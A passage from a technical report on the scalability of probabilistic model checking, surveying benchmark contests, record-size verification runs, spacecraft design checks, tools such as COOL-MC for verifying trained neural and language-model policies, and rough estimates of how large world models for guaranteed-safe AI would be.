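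The specification can enlarge a model too. To check a rule about the order of events, a tool translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that tracks which parts of the rule have been fulfilled. Combining the automaton with the model can multiply the number of states by the size of the automaton. About ten years before the 2023 report, PRISM's translation turned one fairness condition into an automaton with 4 states and two conditions into one with more than 10,000. The translation of three did not finish in a week. More memory could not have prevented this growth. Newer methods avoid the step that caused it and usually produce automata close to the smallest possible size.

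### Models without a compact description

Nearly all the instances so far are written as short programs or similar descriptions. A model learned from data may have no short description, and its author then has to list the states one by one.

Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, tested PRISM on random models whose every state and transition was written out separately in PRISM's language. PRISM read a model with 10,000 states in seconds but could not read one with 100,000 states within an hour. It can read a compact program in seconds even when the program describes tens of millions of states. Writing out every state and transition slows PRISM down because the file becomes very long and the tool has to look up an enormous number of separate entries.

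The UMB file format avoids this problem. It stores the states, choices, outcomes and probabilities as binary arrays, in a layout close to the one the tools use in memory. PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read it, and mcsta can work on the file without converting it. In tests on 36 of QComp's models, Storm loaded a UMB file much faster than it could build the model from a program or read its own older text format.

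The format also lets tools divide the work. In one example, Storm took under three seconds to build the 11,475 states of a model of an attack on Bitcoin, merge them into 7,551 and write the file. mcsta then took 13 seconds to compute the probability of an event occurring within a time limit. Storm's own algorithm for this problem had not finished after two minutes, when the researchers stopped it.

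But a UMB file still has an entry for every state and transition. With 8 bytes per probability and two outcomes per state, the probabilities of a billion-state model take up 16 GB before compression. The format removes the delay in reading a model listed state by state, but explicit engines are still limited by memory. That limit would apply to a learned model with no regularity.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

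Participants proposed the instances themselves, so solving 87 of 96 does not imply a 90% chance of verifying a new model. A developer has little reason to propose a model, such as one with 300 interacting variables, if every tool is certain to fail on it. Since most models have adjustable parameters, a developer can also enlarge one until it is difficult but still feasible to verify.

The organisers also needed correct answers to judge the tools against. They computed these with the most trustworthy method available, usually exact arithmetic for small models and a sound numerical method for large ones. Some instances had no such answer, but the organisers could hardly have judged correctness if most of the models had lacked one.

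The selection also favours symbolic engines. Many of the larger models come from PRISM's own benchmark collection, and Budde and colleagues expected symbolic methods to do better on them than on typical verification problems. PRISM's developers therefore set the tool to switch to its symbolic engine at a smaller model size than usual. The selection put other tools at a disadvantage. For example, STAMINA handles models with infinitely many states by exploring only the likely ones, but the 2020 contest contained no infinite models. Only three instances suited STAMINA, and it solved one of them.

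The 2023 edition appears to be the latest. Its organisers planned to replace the contests on basic problems with a continuous evaluation on QComp's website, but in 2026 the UMB researchers still took their test models from the 2019 and 2020 contests. A fixed set measures progress by the number of instances a tool solves. With default settings, Storm improved from 37 of 43 shared instances in 2019 to 41 of 41 in a similar group in 2020, mostly because it could by then choose its engine automatically. Once a tool solves every instance, its score cannot rise, even if it can later handle models a thousand times larger.

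## Experiments that pushed for the largest models

QComp allowed each tool half an hour and 12 GB of memory. Some researchers have instead tried to check the largest model they could, using hard disks, clusters of computers or runs that lasted most of a day.

### Billions of states on a hard disk

The largest MDP that anyone has checked state by state appears to be a model with 3.573 billion states from Hartmanns and Hermanns' experiments with mcsta. It models a protocol that sends a file in 128 numbered pieces over an unreliable channel and resends each lost piece up to 12 times. They used a computer with a laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and an external 2 TB hard disk, and allowed 12 hours per run. mcsta took 418.5 minutes to build the model and 38 minutes to compute two probabilities of events before a deadline of 512 time units. The run never used more than 1.8 GB of memory.

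Memory use stayed low because mcsta never loads the whole model. The user supplies a formula that assigns every state to a partition, which in this case combines the number of the current piece with the time elapsed. mcsta then builds the model one partition at a time:

1. It loads the states it has already found in the partition, along with a queue of states it has yet to explore.
2. It follows every possible move from the queued states. If a move leads to a new state in the same partition, that state joins the queue.
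3. If a move leads to another partition, mcsta cannot look up the target's position there without loading that partition too. It adds the target to the other partition's queue on disk and gives it a provisional number.
4. It writes the results to disk in order and goes on to the next partition. When it returns, it replaces the provisional numbers with the final ones.

mcsta computes the probabilities by working backwards from the last partition. It loads a partition, updates its values until they converge, saves them, and moves to the one before it. The piece number and the elapsed time never decrease, so no partition leads back to an earlier one and a single pass is enough. The largest of the 2,177 partitions has 4.8 million states, just over a thousandth of the model.

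The protocol has 141.5 million states without the clock that measures the deadline, and the clock multiplies that number by 25. Partitioning can keep this kind of growth from using much more memory. In another of Hartmanns and Hermanns' models, a file server, extending the deadline from 100 to 800 time units raised the number of states from 34 million to 336 million, while memory use stayed at 0.2 to 0.3 GB. A world model with a time limit could be partitioned by time in the same way, but the states possible at a single moment might still not fit in memory.

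These runs used ordinary value iteration, so their results are not sound bounds.

### A smaller model that no engine could check

Hartmanns and Hermanns also tried a model of CSMA/CD, the method by which computers on a shared Ethernet cable wait for a random time after their messages collide. With four computers, and a limit of five on the counter that sets the waiting time, the model has 2.596 billion states. That is 27% fewer than the file-transfer model, but every engine failed:

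- mcsta ran out of memory. Hartmanns and Hermanns had partitioned the states by the total number of collisions so far, which, going by the smaller versions, gives only 20 partitions. Even an equal split would put 130 million states in each, or about 10 GB at 76 bytes per state. The real split is far from equal: in the next smaller version, with 133 million states, one of the 16 partitions held a quarter of them.
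- PRISM's hybrid engine also ran out of memory. The states' values alone would take 21 GB.
- PRISM's fully symbolic engine reached the 12-hour limit.

The decision diagrams for CSMA/CD are large because the model is irregular. Klein and colleagues measured 1.14 million nodes for the version with 133 million states. In the same tests, a contract-signing model with five million times as many states needed only 616,370 nodes.

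Verifying the CSMA/CD model may still be possible despite this failure. Hartmanns and Hermanns wrote their partitioning formulas by hand and kept them simple, and they point to existing methods that find better ones automatically. A server with more memory might also have been enough. But the comparison shows that the number of states is a poor guide to whether a checker can handle a model.

### Bluetooth: 56 billion states in 1 GB of memory

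*A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) used PRISM to work out how long two Bluetooth devices take to find each other. One device sends messages on 32 frequencies in a fixed, complicated order. The other listens on one frequency for about 11 milliseconds, sleeps for about 629, and listens again. Once it hears a message, it replies and waits a random time before listening again.

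The offset between the two devices' clocks is unknown when the search begins, which leaves 17,179,869,184 possible starting states. Duflot and colleagues wanted to calculate the expected time from each one. A single Markov chain covering all of them was too large for their computer, a Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory, so they split it into 32 chains according to the frequency on which the listening device starts.

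When the sending device waits for one reply, each chain has about 3.4 billion states. PRISM built each one in under a minute and analysed it in one or two seconds. With two replies, each chain has about 56 billion states and took 80 minutes to build and 165 minutes to analyse. Building and analysing all 32 of these chains, which together have 1.8 trillion states, would take about five and a half days at that rate.

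At 76 bytes per state, an explicit engine would need 4.3 TB for one of the larger chains. According to PRISM's *Bluetooth Device Discovery*, the decision diagram for such a chain takes 35 MB. The diagram is small because both devices use counters to step through their frequencies, and the same few rules apply at almost every counter value. The only random event is the wait after a reply, which has 128 equally likely lengths.

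The values also have to be stored compactly, since a separate one for each of 56 billion states would take 450 GB. This is easy with one reply, because nothing random happens before it. Each starting state leads to an exact time, and these times fall into five bands, each 36 clock ticks wide, so about 180 different values are enough for all 17 billion starting states. With two replies, the random wait affects the times and makes them less regular. There are 16 times as many states but 132 times as many diagram nodes (1.8 million, up from 13,713). For three to five replies, Duflot and colleagues had to divide the starting states more finely and obtained only some of the results.

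They had also simplified the model by hand. While the listening device sleeps, nothing random happens for 2,012 ticks, so they replaced those ticks with a single step. They also skipped any listening period in which the device was certain to hear nothing. In one experiment this reduced the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the time to check it from over 15 hours to two seconds. The reduction is equivalent to removing about eight yes-or-no variables and doesn't change the answers, but finding it took people who understood the protocol.

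The exhaustive analysis found rare cases that a simulation would probably miss. With two replies, the longest expected time is 5.177 seconds, and only 518 of the 17 billion starting states lead to it. A simulation with a random starting state would begin in one of them about once in 33 million runs.

### Contract signing: 663 trillion states in under two minutes

The contract-signing model that Klein and colleagues tested is far larger. It is a Markov chain for a protocol in which two parties exchange secrets bit by bit, to keep either from getting the other's commitment without giving its own. With 20 pairs of secrets per party, it has 663,005,511,548,926 states. PRISM's fully symbolic engine computed the probability of an unfair outcome in 104 seconds on a server with 192 GB of memory, with the decision diagrams limited to 10 GB.

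This was so quick because the huge number of states comes mostly from coin flips that hardly affect one another, and such flips add little to a decision diagram. For all four versions that Klein and colleagues list, with n = 5, 10, 15 and 20 pairs, the number of states is exactly (30n + 3) × 4ⁿ − 2, which fits a protocol with 30n + 3 stages and 2n coin flips whose results the state has to record. In the largest version, the 40 coin flips multiply the number of states by 1.1 trillion. Going from 5 pairs to 20 multiplies the states by 4.2 billion, but the diagram's nodes by only 7 and the computing time by 27.

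### Clusters and graphics processors

Researchers have used disks to solve large Markov chains since the 1990s. In *An efficient disk-based tool for solving very large Markov models* (1997), Deavours and Sanders handled up to 10 million states on a workstation with 128 MB of memory and 4 GB of disk space. Their tool kept the model on disk but held every state's value in memory. *A Symbolic Out-of-Core Solution Method for Markov Models* (2002) instead keeps the model in memory as a decision diagram and stores the values on disk.

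In *Parallel iterative solution method for large sparse linear equation systems*, Mehmood and Crowcroft (2005) divided the work between 24 computers with 4 GB of memory each. Their largest model, of a server that attends to 25 stations in turn, is a continuous-time Markov chain with 1,258,291,200 states. Computing how much of its time the system spends in each state in the long run took 7 hours 54 minutes. A factory model with about a billion states took 21 hours, and a less regular one with 724 million states took more than 37 hours.

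A cluster adds memory more effectively than speed. On a model with 111 million states, a round of the calculation took 28.2 seconds on one computer and 6.1 seconds on 24, a speed-up of 4.6. The computers had to exchange values in every round, and other users shared the cluster. Mehmood and Crowcroft also had to choose a method that uses only values from the previous round, because this makes the work easy to divide. A single computer can use each new value immediately, which typically reduces the number of rounds.

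Graphics processors (GPUs), by contrast, are fast but usually have less memory. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents software that runs value iteration on a GPU for MDPs whose probabilities are given as ranges. On the largest of 35 test models, computing a probability over 200 steps took PRISM 1,235 seconds. The new software took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 on a GPU, so about a factor of 3 came from better programming and a factor of 12 from the GPU. A 41-fold speedup would leave time for about five more yes-or-no variables, but the GPU had only 6 GB of memory. The test models had at most tens of millions of transitions, far fewer than the models people had already checked on disks and clusters.

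### How far the record has moved

The table lists the largest result from each of these experiments. The "variables" column gives the number of yes-or-no variables that would produce the same number of states if every combination could occur.

| Year | Model | States | Variables | Engine | Hardware | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Markov chain | 10 million | 23 | Explicit, model on disk | Workstation, 128 MB | Long-run probabilities |
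| 2005 | Server with 25 stations (continuous-time chain) | 1.26 billion | 30 | Model as a diagram, values listed | 24 computers, 4 GB each | Long-run probabilities |
| 2006 | Bluetooth, two replies (Markov chain) | 56 billion | 36 | Symbolic | PC, 1 GB | Expected time |
| 2015 | File transfer (MDP) | 3.57 billion | 32 | Explicit, all on disk | PC, 8 GB | Probabilities before a deadline |
| 2016 | Contract signing (Markov chain) | 663 trillion | 49 | Symbolic | Server, 192 GB | Probability of unfairness |
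| 2024 | Largest GPU test (MDP with ranges) | At most tens of millions | Under 27 | Explicit | GPU, 6 GB | Probability within 200 steps |

From 1997 to 2015, the largest model checked with explicit methods grew by a factor of 357, equivalent to adding about 8.5 binary variables. Hardware accounts for 3.8 of those variables, slightly less than half, because mcsta used 14 times as much memory as Deavours and Sanders' workstation had. The other 4.7 come from algorithms that use less memory per state, about half a byte instead of 13, because mcsta keeps the values on disk as well as the model. This saving depends on the model splitting into small partitions, so it helps with the file transfer model but not with CSMA/CD.

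Most of the growth in model size had happened by 2005. Since then, the record among engines that store a separate value for each state has risen from 1.26 to 3.57 billion states, equivalent to adding about one and a half binary variables to the model. No result after 2015 appears to have beaten it.

The hardware had room for a larger model. The file-transfer model took up 30 GB of a 2 TB disk. At the same number of bytes per state, the disk could have held about 240 billion states, and at the same speed mcsta would have needed 19 days to build them. Someone willing to wait that long could therefore probably add about six variables to the record, if the model splits up well.

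The symbolic results rose by 13.5 variables between 2006 and 2016, but this is little evidence of progress in algorithms, because the 2016 contract-signing model is much more regular than the 2006 Bluetooth one. PRISM could already check the contract-signing model in 104 seconds, and Klein and colleagues' new technique, which reorders the diagram's variables, cut that to 80. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2025 survey still uses the Bluetooth chains as its example of a very large symbolic analysis, although engineers have since reported a spacecraft model with 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states.

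## Case studies in engineering and with trained neural policies

Engineers have to model the system they are building, however irregular it is, whereas researchers trying for a record can pick a model that is easy to enlarge. Many of the engineers' questions also don't involve probability. Engineers built the spacecraft model with 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states for a study of this kind, and they computed no probabilities on it.

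### Two models of the same satellite

The European Space Agency commissioned COMPASS, a toolset for checking spacecraft designs, and tried it on a satellite then in development. *Spacecraft Early Design Validation using Formal Methods* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2014) describes two pilot projects, one on the satellite's preliminary design and one on the more detailed design that followed.

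COMPASS users describe a component's normal behaviour and its faults separately. In a small example, a battery loses charge steadily, dies once in 1,000 time units on average, and recovers in one out of five resets. The toolset then injects the faults by combining the two descriptions into a model whose states record both what each component is doing and what is wrong with it.

The first model took six months. It has 86 components and 48,421,100 states as long as nothing fails. The modeller had already simplified the design, for example by replacing the angle of sunlight on a sensor with a yes-or-no variable for whether the Sun shines on it. The design documents contained many thousands of requirements, and the team selected 24 to check. Many of the others were too vague or only listed parts the satellite should have.

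The team injected nine groups of faults, which multiplied the model's number of states by between 3 and 213,563, depending on the group. The largest factor gives about 10 trillion states. The number of faults in a group did not predict the growth. Failures that affect the whole satellite, such as those of a processor module, added more behaviour than the failure of an Earth sensor.

The team therefore switched on only the faults that each analysis needed. Most of the analyses were not probabilistic:

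| Question | Probabilistic? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do 16 required properties hold? | No | Answered in 224 to 677 seconds |
| Which combinations of faults force the satellite into safe mode? | No | Fault tree with 66 nodes after 2 hours |
| Which signals show that this has happened? | No | Answered in 19 minutes |
| Which faults could explain those signals? | No | Answered in 6 hours |
| Can operators always recognise a double Earth sensor failure? | No | Stopped after 7 days |
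| How reliable is the satellite when a sensor fails? | Yes | Out of memory after 9 hours |
| How likely is the event at the top of the fault tree? | Yes | Answered in a split second |

(In safe mode, a satellite does only what it needs to survive until ground control can help.)

The reliability analysis failed before computing a probability. COMPASS first finds the reachable states symbolically and attaches the failure rates. It then merges states that behave alike and passes the resulting Markov chain to a probabilistic checker. The merging step ran out of memory on a computer with 192 GB.

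The fault tree gave a cruder estimate. It lists the smallest sets of faults that together cause an event, and the probability of each set can be calculated without listing the model's states. If two batteries both have to fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.01, that set has a probability of 0.0001. But a fault tree leaves out much of the timing, so it may count both batteries as failed at once even if a reset restored the first before the second failed. Bozzano and colleagues describe the tree as a conservative approximation, meaning it errs towards overstating the risk. COMPASS found the tree by a non-probabilistic search, so engineers who accept a cruder figure can get one even for a model on which the precise method fails.

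For the second pilot, a more experienced modeller spent a year on a design whose documents were about twice as detailed. The new model has 246 components, almost three times as many as the first, but only 2,341 states when nothing fails. Part of the reduction came from stricter conditions on when a component can change. For instance, a battery charges or discharges only while its subsystem is on and no fault signal is active.

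| Fault in the solar array | Reachable states | Time to find them | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,341 | 6 hours | 1.2 GB |
| Permanent | 403 million | 1.5 hours | 3.6 GB |
| Transient (it can come and go) | 135.9 billion | 180 hours | 14 GB |

The remodelling reduced the number of fault-free states by a factor of about 20,000, as much as removing 14 yes-or-no variables would. Allowing a single transient fault then multiplied the number by 58 million, as much as adding 26 such variables would, probably because a satellite without faults never uses any of the model's 162 recovery procedures. A world model for a safety guarantee would also have to cover abnormal situations, so the number of states in normal operation would be a poor guide to its full size.

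Finding 2,341 states in one version of the model took four times as long as finding 403 million in another. Bozzano and colleagues point to the order of the variables in the decision diagrams, which can suit one version better than another.

All three runs only determined which states are reachable. An explicit engine would need about 10 TB just to store the 135.9 billion states at 76 bytes each. The second pilot concentrated on diagnosability, which is whether operators can recognise a fault from the signals they see. Checking this involves no probabilities. For a permanent battery fault, the check took four and a half days on the whole satellite and 259 seconds on the power subsystem alone.

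### A spacecraft design with 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states

*Model checking of spacecraft operational designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, measures how large an early spacecraft design can become before model checkers fail. Each component in the design is a state machine with a few modes, such as "off" and "on" for the payload. Central machines represent the spacecraft as a whole and its attitude control. Constraints rule out dangerous or useless combinations of modes, such as precise pointing while the reaction wheels are off.

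The larger versions of the design contain extra copies of equipment such as batteries, sensors and thrusters. The smallest version has 9 machines and 3,273 states, and the largest has 254 machines and 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states, about as many as 262 yes-or-no variables can represent. On average, each added machine doubled the number of states.

Chrszon and colleagues used PRISM and Storm to check the design for deadlocks, which are states in which no machine can make a move. In separate runs, they checked that every mode is reachable and that no machine gets stuck in one. The design contains no probabilities, so they gave every move a probability of 1 to make it work with these tools. For a deadlock check, a symbolic engine only has to represent a set of states, without a value for each one.

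Each run had 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory. Even without messages between the machines, PRISM's explicit engine stopped at 19 machines and Storm's at 24. If the number of states doubles with each machine, 24 machines have around 100 million states, which is about what fits into 10 GB at 76 bytes per state. The symbolic engines did far better, but their results depended on how the machines communicated:

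| Messages between machines | Largest design checked for deadlocks | Symbolic tools that managed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 machines | Storm, PRISM and NuSMV |
| Synchronous | 254 machines | Storm only |
| Asynchronous, queues hold one message | 37 machines | Storm only |
| Asynchronous, queues hold three messages | 26 machines | Storm only |

NuSMV is a symbolic checker for models without probabilities. The researchers tested no design with more than 254 machines, so the actual limit without messages may be much higher.

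The decision diagrams can stay small because the copied machines depend on the central ones but not on each other. For example, a spacecraft might have three modes (idle, prepare and operate) and 250 devices that may be on only in operate mode. In that mode, the devices can be on or off in any combination, which gives 2²⁵⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁷⁵. A diagram of the possible states needs only about 250 nodes. It tests the mode first, then checks that each device is off if the mode is idle or prepare. In operate mode it needs no further tests. If each device's setting also depended on those of several others, the diagram would have to track many settings at once and could grow exponentially.

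Messages create dependencies of this kind. A synchronous message requires the sender and the receiver to move at the same moment. This rules out some combinations of states, so the number of states grows more slowly in the version with synchronous messages than in any other. Yet PRISM, which had handled 254 machines without messages, ran out of time with far fewer machines on this version. How strongly the parts depend on each other therefore mattered more than the number of states.

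An asynchronous message waits in a queue until the receiver reads it. A queue that holds up to three messages of two kinds has 15 possible contents, and its current contents depend on what the sender did earlier. The queue therefore adds both states and dependencies to the model. The engines ran out of memory rather than time.

Chrszon and colleagues still consider model checking practical for early spacecraft designs, because few of these have close to 250 machines. An AI system's surroundings are harder to check, because people and computers often communicate asynchronously, leaving messages for others to read later. A world model that included such messages would resemble the versions for which checking stopped at 26 to 37 machines.

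### Probabilistic analysis in other fields

Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 publications from PRISM's bibliography by field for their 2025 survey of applications. In safety engineering, the models are usually Markov chains and the questions tend to be simple, such as whether the rate of dangerous failures stays below a technical standard's limit. The survey's examples include fault-tree studies of railway infrastructure and vehicle guidance systems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also warn that the analysis can take a lot of computation if the probabilities are very low or the system has many components.

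Many of the models are fairly abstract. They describe how the participants in a protocol or the components of a network interact, but not how each one works inside. Engineers have learned useful things from such models. An analysis of a method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts uncovered a flaw in an earlier analysis of it. Security researchers have used an MDP, with the attacker making the choices, to find the best sequence of requests for working out someone's PIN.

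In one case, checks of individual models supported a conjecture that later became a general theorem. In 2005, McIver and Morgan studied Herman's algorithm, which lets a network return to normal operation from any faulty configuration. They conjectured which starting configurations take longest on average to recover, and tested the conjecture with a probabilistic model checker. Such checks cover only the networks given to the tool. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in general more than ten years later.

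### How a neural network becomes a Markov chain

In the corridor example, the designer knows whether the robot strides or creeps, but if a neural network controls the robot, the robot's choices are hard to read from the network's weights. Such networks usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state.

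Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that combines a trained policy with an MDP of its environment:

1. The tool starts in the initial state and feeds the values of that state's variables into the network.
2. It adds only those next states that the network's chosen action can lead to.
3. It repeats this for every new state until it finds no more.
4. Storm computes the requested probability on the resulting Markov chain.

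In the corridor, a network that strides on the second square would give a chain with a risk of 0.145, and a network that creeps there would give a chain with a risk of 0.24. The network's internal structure doesn't matter, because the tool only needs the network's decision in each state.

How many states this saves depends on the task:

| Task | States in the full MDP | States under the policy | Result for the policy |
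|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | Never runs out of fuel |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 546 steps on average before a collision |
| Ordering blood platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 2.9% risk of running out within 200 steps |
| Maintaining three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 3.55% risk that a bridge fails within 20 years |

Fixing the policy removes few states in the obstacle task. On a 10 × 10 grid, the chain has exactly a million states, one for each way of placing the agent and the two obstacles on 100 squares. But fixing the policy reduced the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which let Storm check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP on the same laptop. On a 12 × 12 grid, the tool built the chain of almost 3 million states, but Storm could not check it.

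Building each chain was the slowest step. The chain with a million states took 52 minutes to build and under four minutes to check. At that rate, a chain with a billion states would take 36 days to build. The largest chain that Storm checked has 1.77 million states. The file-transfer model that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked from disk has about 2,000 times as many.

Restricting the model to the trained policy removes far more states in *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026), which is based on a Dutch blood bank. Platelets keep for only a few days, so ordering too many is wasteful, and ordering too few is dangerous. The state records the weekday, the stock in each of five age groups, the order on its way, and whether the next event is an order or a delivery to hospitals. These variables allow 12 billion combinations, but only 1.68 million can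 be reached, and the trained policy reaches only 5,209. The model counts platelets in units of four pools. Counting single pools would allow about 3,500 times as many combinations.

**Bridges.** The full MDP in *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance* (Gross, 2026) was small enough to check directly. Gross found that the best possible policy has a failure probability of 0, compared with 3.55% for the trained one. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so neither figure is an estimate for real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that Storm can compute the best policy for a small MDP, but not feasibly for larger ones. Engineers with a larger network of bridges might therefore be able to measure a policy's risk but not how much safer another policy could be.

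Gross also used the bridge model to test whether the network schedules too little maintenance near the end of the 20 years, since failures after that period would not reduce its reward. He changed the network's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%.

### What the guarantee covers

A result from COOL-MC applies to one trained network in one model, so any further training requires a new check. Whether the computed probability is a sound bound depends on which of Storm's algorithms the user selects. The network's action must also depend only on the current state.

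If the model also leaves people's behaviour open, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, it has to include every state that people's choices could lead to. This could undo much of the reduction in the number of states.

COOL-MC can already leave some choices open. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. The tool can keep every action that the network would choose at any of these levels, and Storm then computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all of them.

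Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows that checking only the most likely action can be misleading. In a climbing game, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0. Including every action the policy might take gave a probability of 1, presumably because even an unlikely wrong move happens eventually in a game without a time limit. It also raised the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960, which is as many as the MDP has without any policy.

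### Continuous positions and speeds

COOL-MC requires a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a real robot vary continuously. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduces MOSAIC, a method for such systems. It groups the infinitely many states into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable.

MOSAIC computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds prove that the network chooses the same action everywhere in the box, MOSAIC computes a new box that contains every place the action can lead to. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. The result is an MDP whose states are boxes and whose nondeterminism represents uncertainty about where in a box the system is. The MDP's maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability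 from every point in the starting box.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems: keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They made the systems unreliable by giving each command a 0.2 probability of executing twice. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons.

| Problem | Continuous variables | States in the MDP | Time | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
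| Pendulum | 2 | About 225,000 | 50 minutes | 7 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | About 75,000 | 30 minutes | 7 |

The guarantee covers infinitely many starting points, unlike COOL-MC's. It also avoids the problem of when to stop value iteration, because seven steps take exactly seven rounds. But seven steps are a very short time for these systems, whose training runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. Covering more steps requires more boxes, and the boxes become less precise as the possible positions spread out. Splitting the risky boxes more finely improved the pendulum's bounds but raised the number of states from 160,000 to 225,000.

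A later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an action can then differ between states in the same box, so the paper used MDPs with ranges of probabilities.

### Language models as policies

The policy can also be a large language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to the language model in words and translate its answer into an action. They then build the reachable states as COOL-MC does. In standard grid worlds, the openly available language models they tested generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning.

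They fixed the random seed so that a language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In ordinary use, language models often pick their words partly at random, which could lead to many more reachable states, as in the climbing game. Each prompt also describes only the current state, and giving the language model a memory of its earlier steps would multiply the states further.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026) used two language models to write the weights of a small policy network instead of training it. The language model receives the PRISM program and the requirement, and Storm checks the network it writes. If the network violates the requirement, the language model receives the computed probability along with sample states and actions, and revises the weights. In all 18 runs on three environments, the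 first network reached the best possible probability.

Gross also tested a stricter safety requirement about fuel reserves, and the process produced a network that met it in all six runs. In one run, the language model had corrected its network using a dataset of optimal actions, which raised the network's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement. One round of feedback from Storm fixed the violation.

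## How large the world models of guaranteed-safe AI would be

The largest Markov chain in the COOL-MC studies describes an agent avoiding two obstacles on a small grid. Guaranteed-safe AI would need models of roads, homes and human bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight problems that their approach might solve, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. They don't estimate how many states any of the world models would have, which depends on what each model has to contain.

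### What a world model has to contain

As Dalrymple and colleagues define it, a world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should allow for more than can really happen, so that any error overstates the risk. It also has to predict the consequences of any output the AI might give.

The model doesn't have to be complete. A model of the delivery robot's corridor can leave out the colour of the walls, unless the robot's camera might mistake a red wall for the exit. So a variable can matter even if it isn't in the specification.

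Leaving out detail makes a model easier to verify but can make its predictions less accurate, and small inaccuracies add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a robot's world model has ten steps per second and ε is one in a million. A day has 864,000 steps, so the formula guarantees only a 42% chance that the robot stays safe all day. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be about one in 86 million.

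One way to limit the problem is to verify the AI for a short period at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that at the end of each period the AI should shut down or switch to a safe mode, unless the verifier has approved it for the next one.

The proposal to model people with nondeterminism reduces the number of variables, because the model doesn't have to track what people remember, feel or plan. But if the model allowed every behaviour, a pedestrian could jump in front of any car and a patient could take ten times the prescribed dose. The designer has to add assumptions, such as a maximum walking speed, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone breaks them.

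Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the AI's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic cause-and-effect models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
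| 3 | One or more probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

This scale measures how far people can trust a model, and a model at any level from 1 to 4 could be small or enormous. Designers can also mix levels in a single system, perhaps using level 5 for its sensors and a much lower level for its interactions with people.

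Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For these, they suggest having language models write the world model as a program, or learning a range of possible models from data, each with its own probability. A checker could verify 1,000 candidate models one at a time, which takes more time but no more memory than verifying one. But if the AI learns from experience which candidate is right, the state must also include what it has learned so far.

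A common objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a model can be accurate enough for planning and still be far too large to verify. A planner only has to predict the consequences of the plans it considers, whereas a verifier has to cover every course of events and everything people might do. Meteorologists, for example, run accurate models of the atmosphere every day without computing every way the weather could develop.

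### Estimating the number of states

The sizes in this part are rough calculations from invented but plausible assumptions, not published figures. Each is the product of the number of values that each variable can take.

**A road scene.** For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want formal models of the car's other components, the people and objects around it, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. The moving agents alone produce a very large number of states:

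1. Divide a 50-metre square into squares half a metre wide. This gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 positions.
2. Allow 8 headings and 10 speeds. Each agent then has 10,000 × 8 × 10 = 800,000 states.
3. Put ten agents in the scene. Together they have 800,000¹⁰ states, or about 10⁵⁹.

That is almost a billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Even two agents together have 640 billion states, about 180 times as many as the file-transfer model that Hartmanns and Hermanns checked from disk.

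Other assumptions can shrink the total a great deal, but they still leave too many states for a model checker to verify. Excluding states in which two agents share a square removes less than half a percent of them. If buildings cover nine tenths of the squares and agents can occupy only the rest, 10⁴⁹ states remain. A much cruder model, with 20 × 20 positions, 4 headings and 4 speeds for each agent, has 10³⁸. If the guarantee covers just the next few seconds, and each agent can reach only 1,000 of its 800,000 states in that time, 10³⁰ remain.

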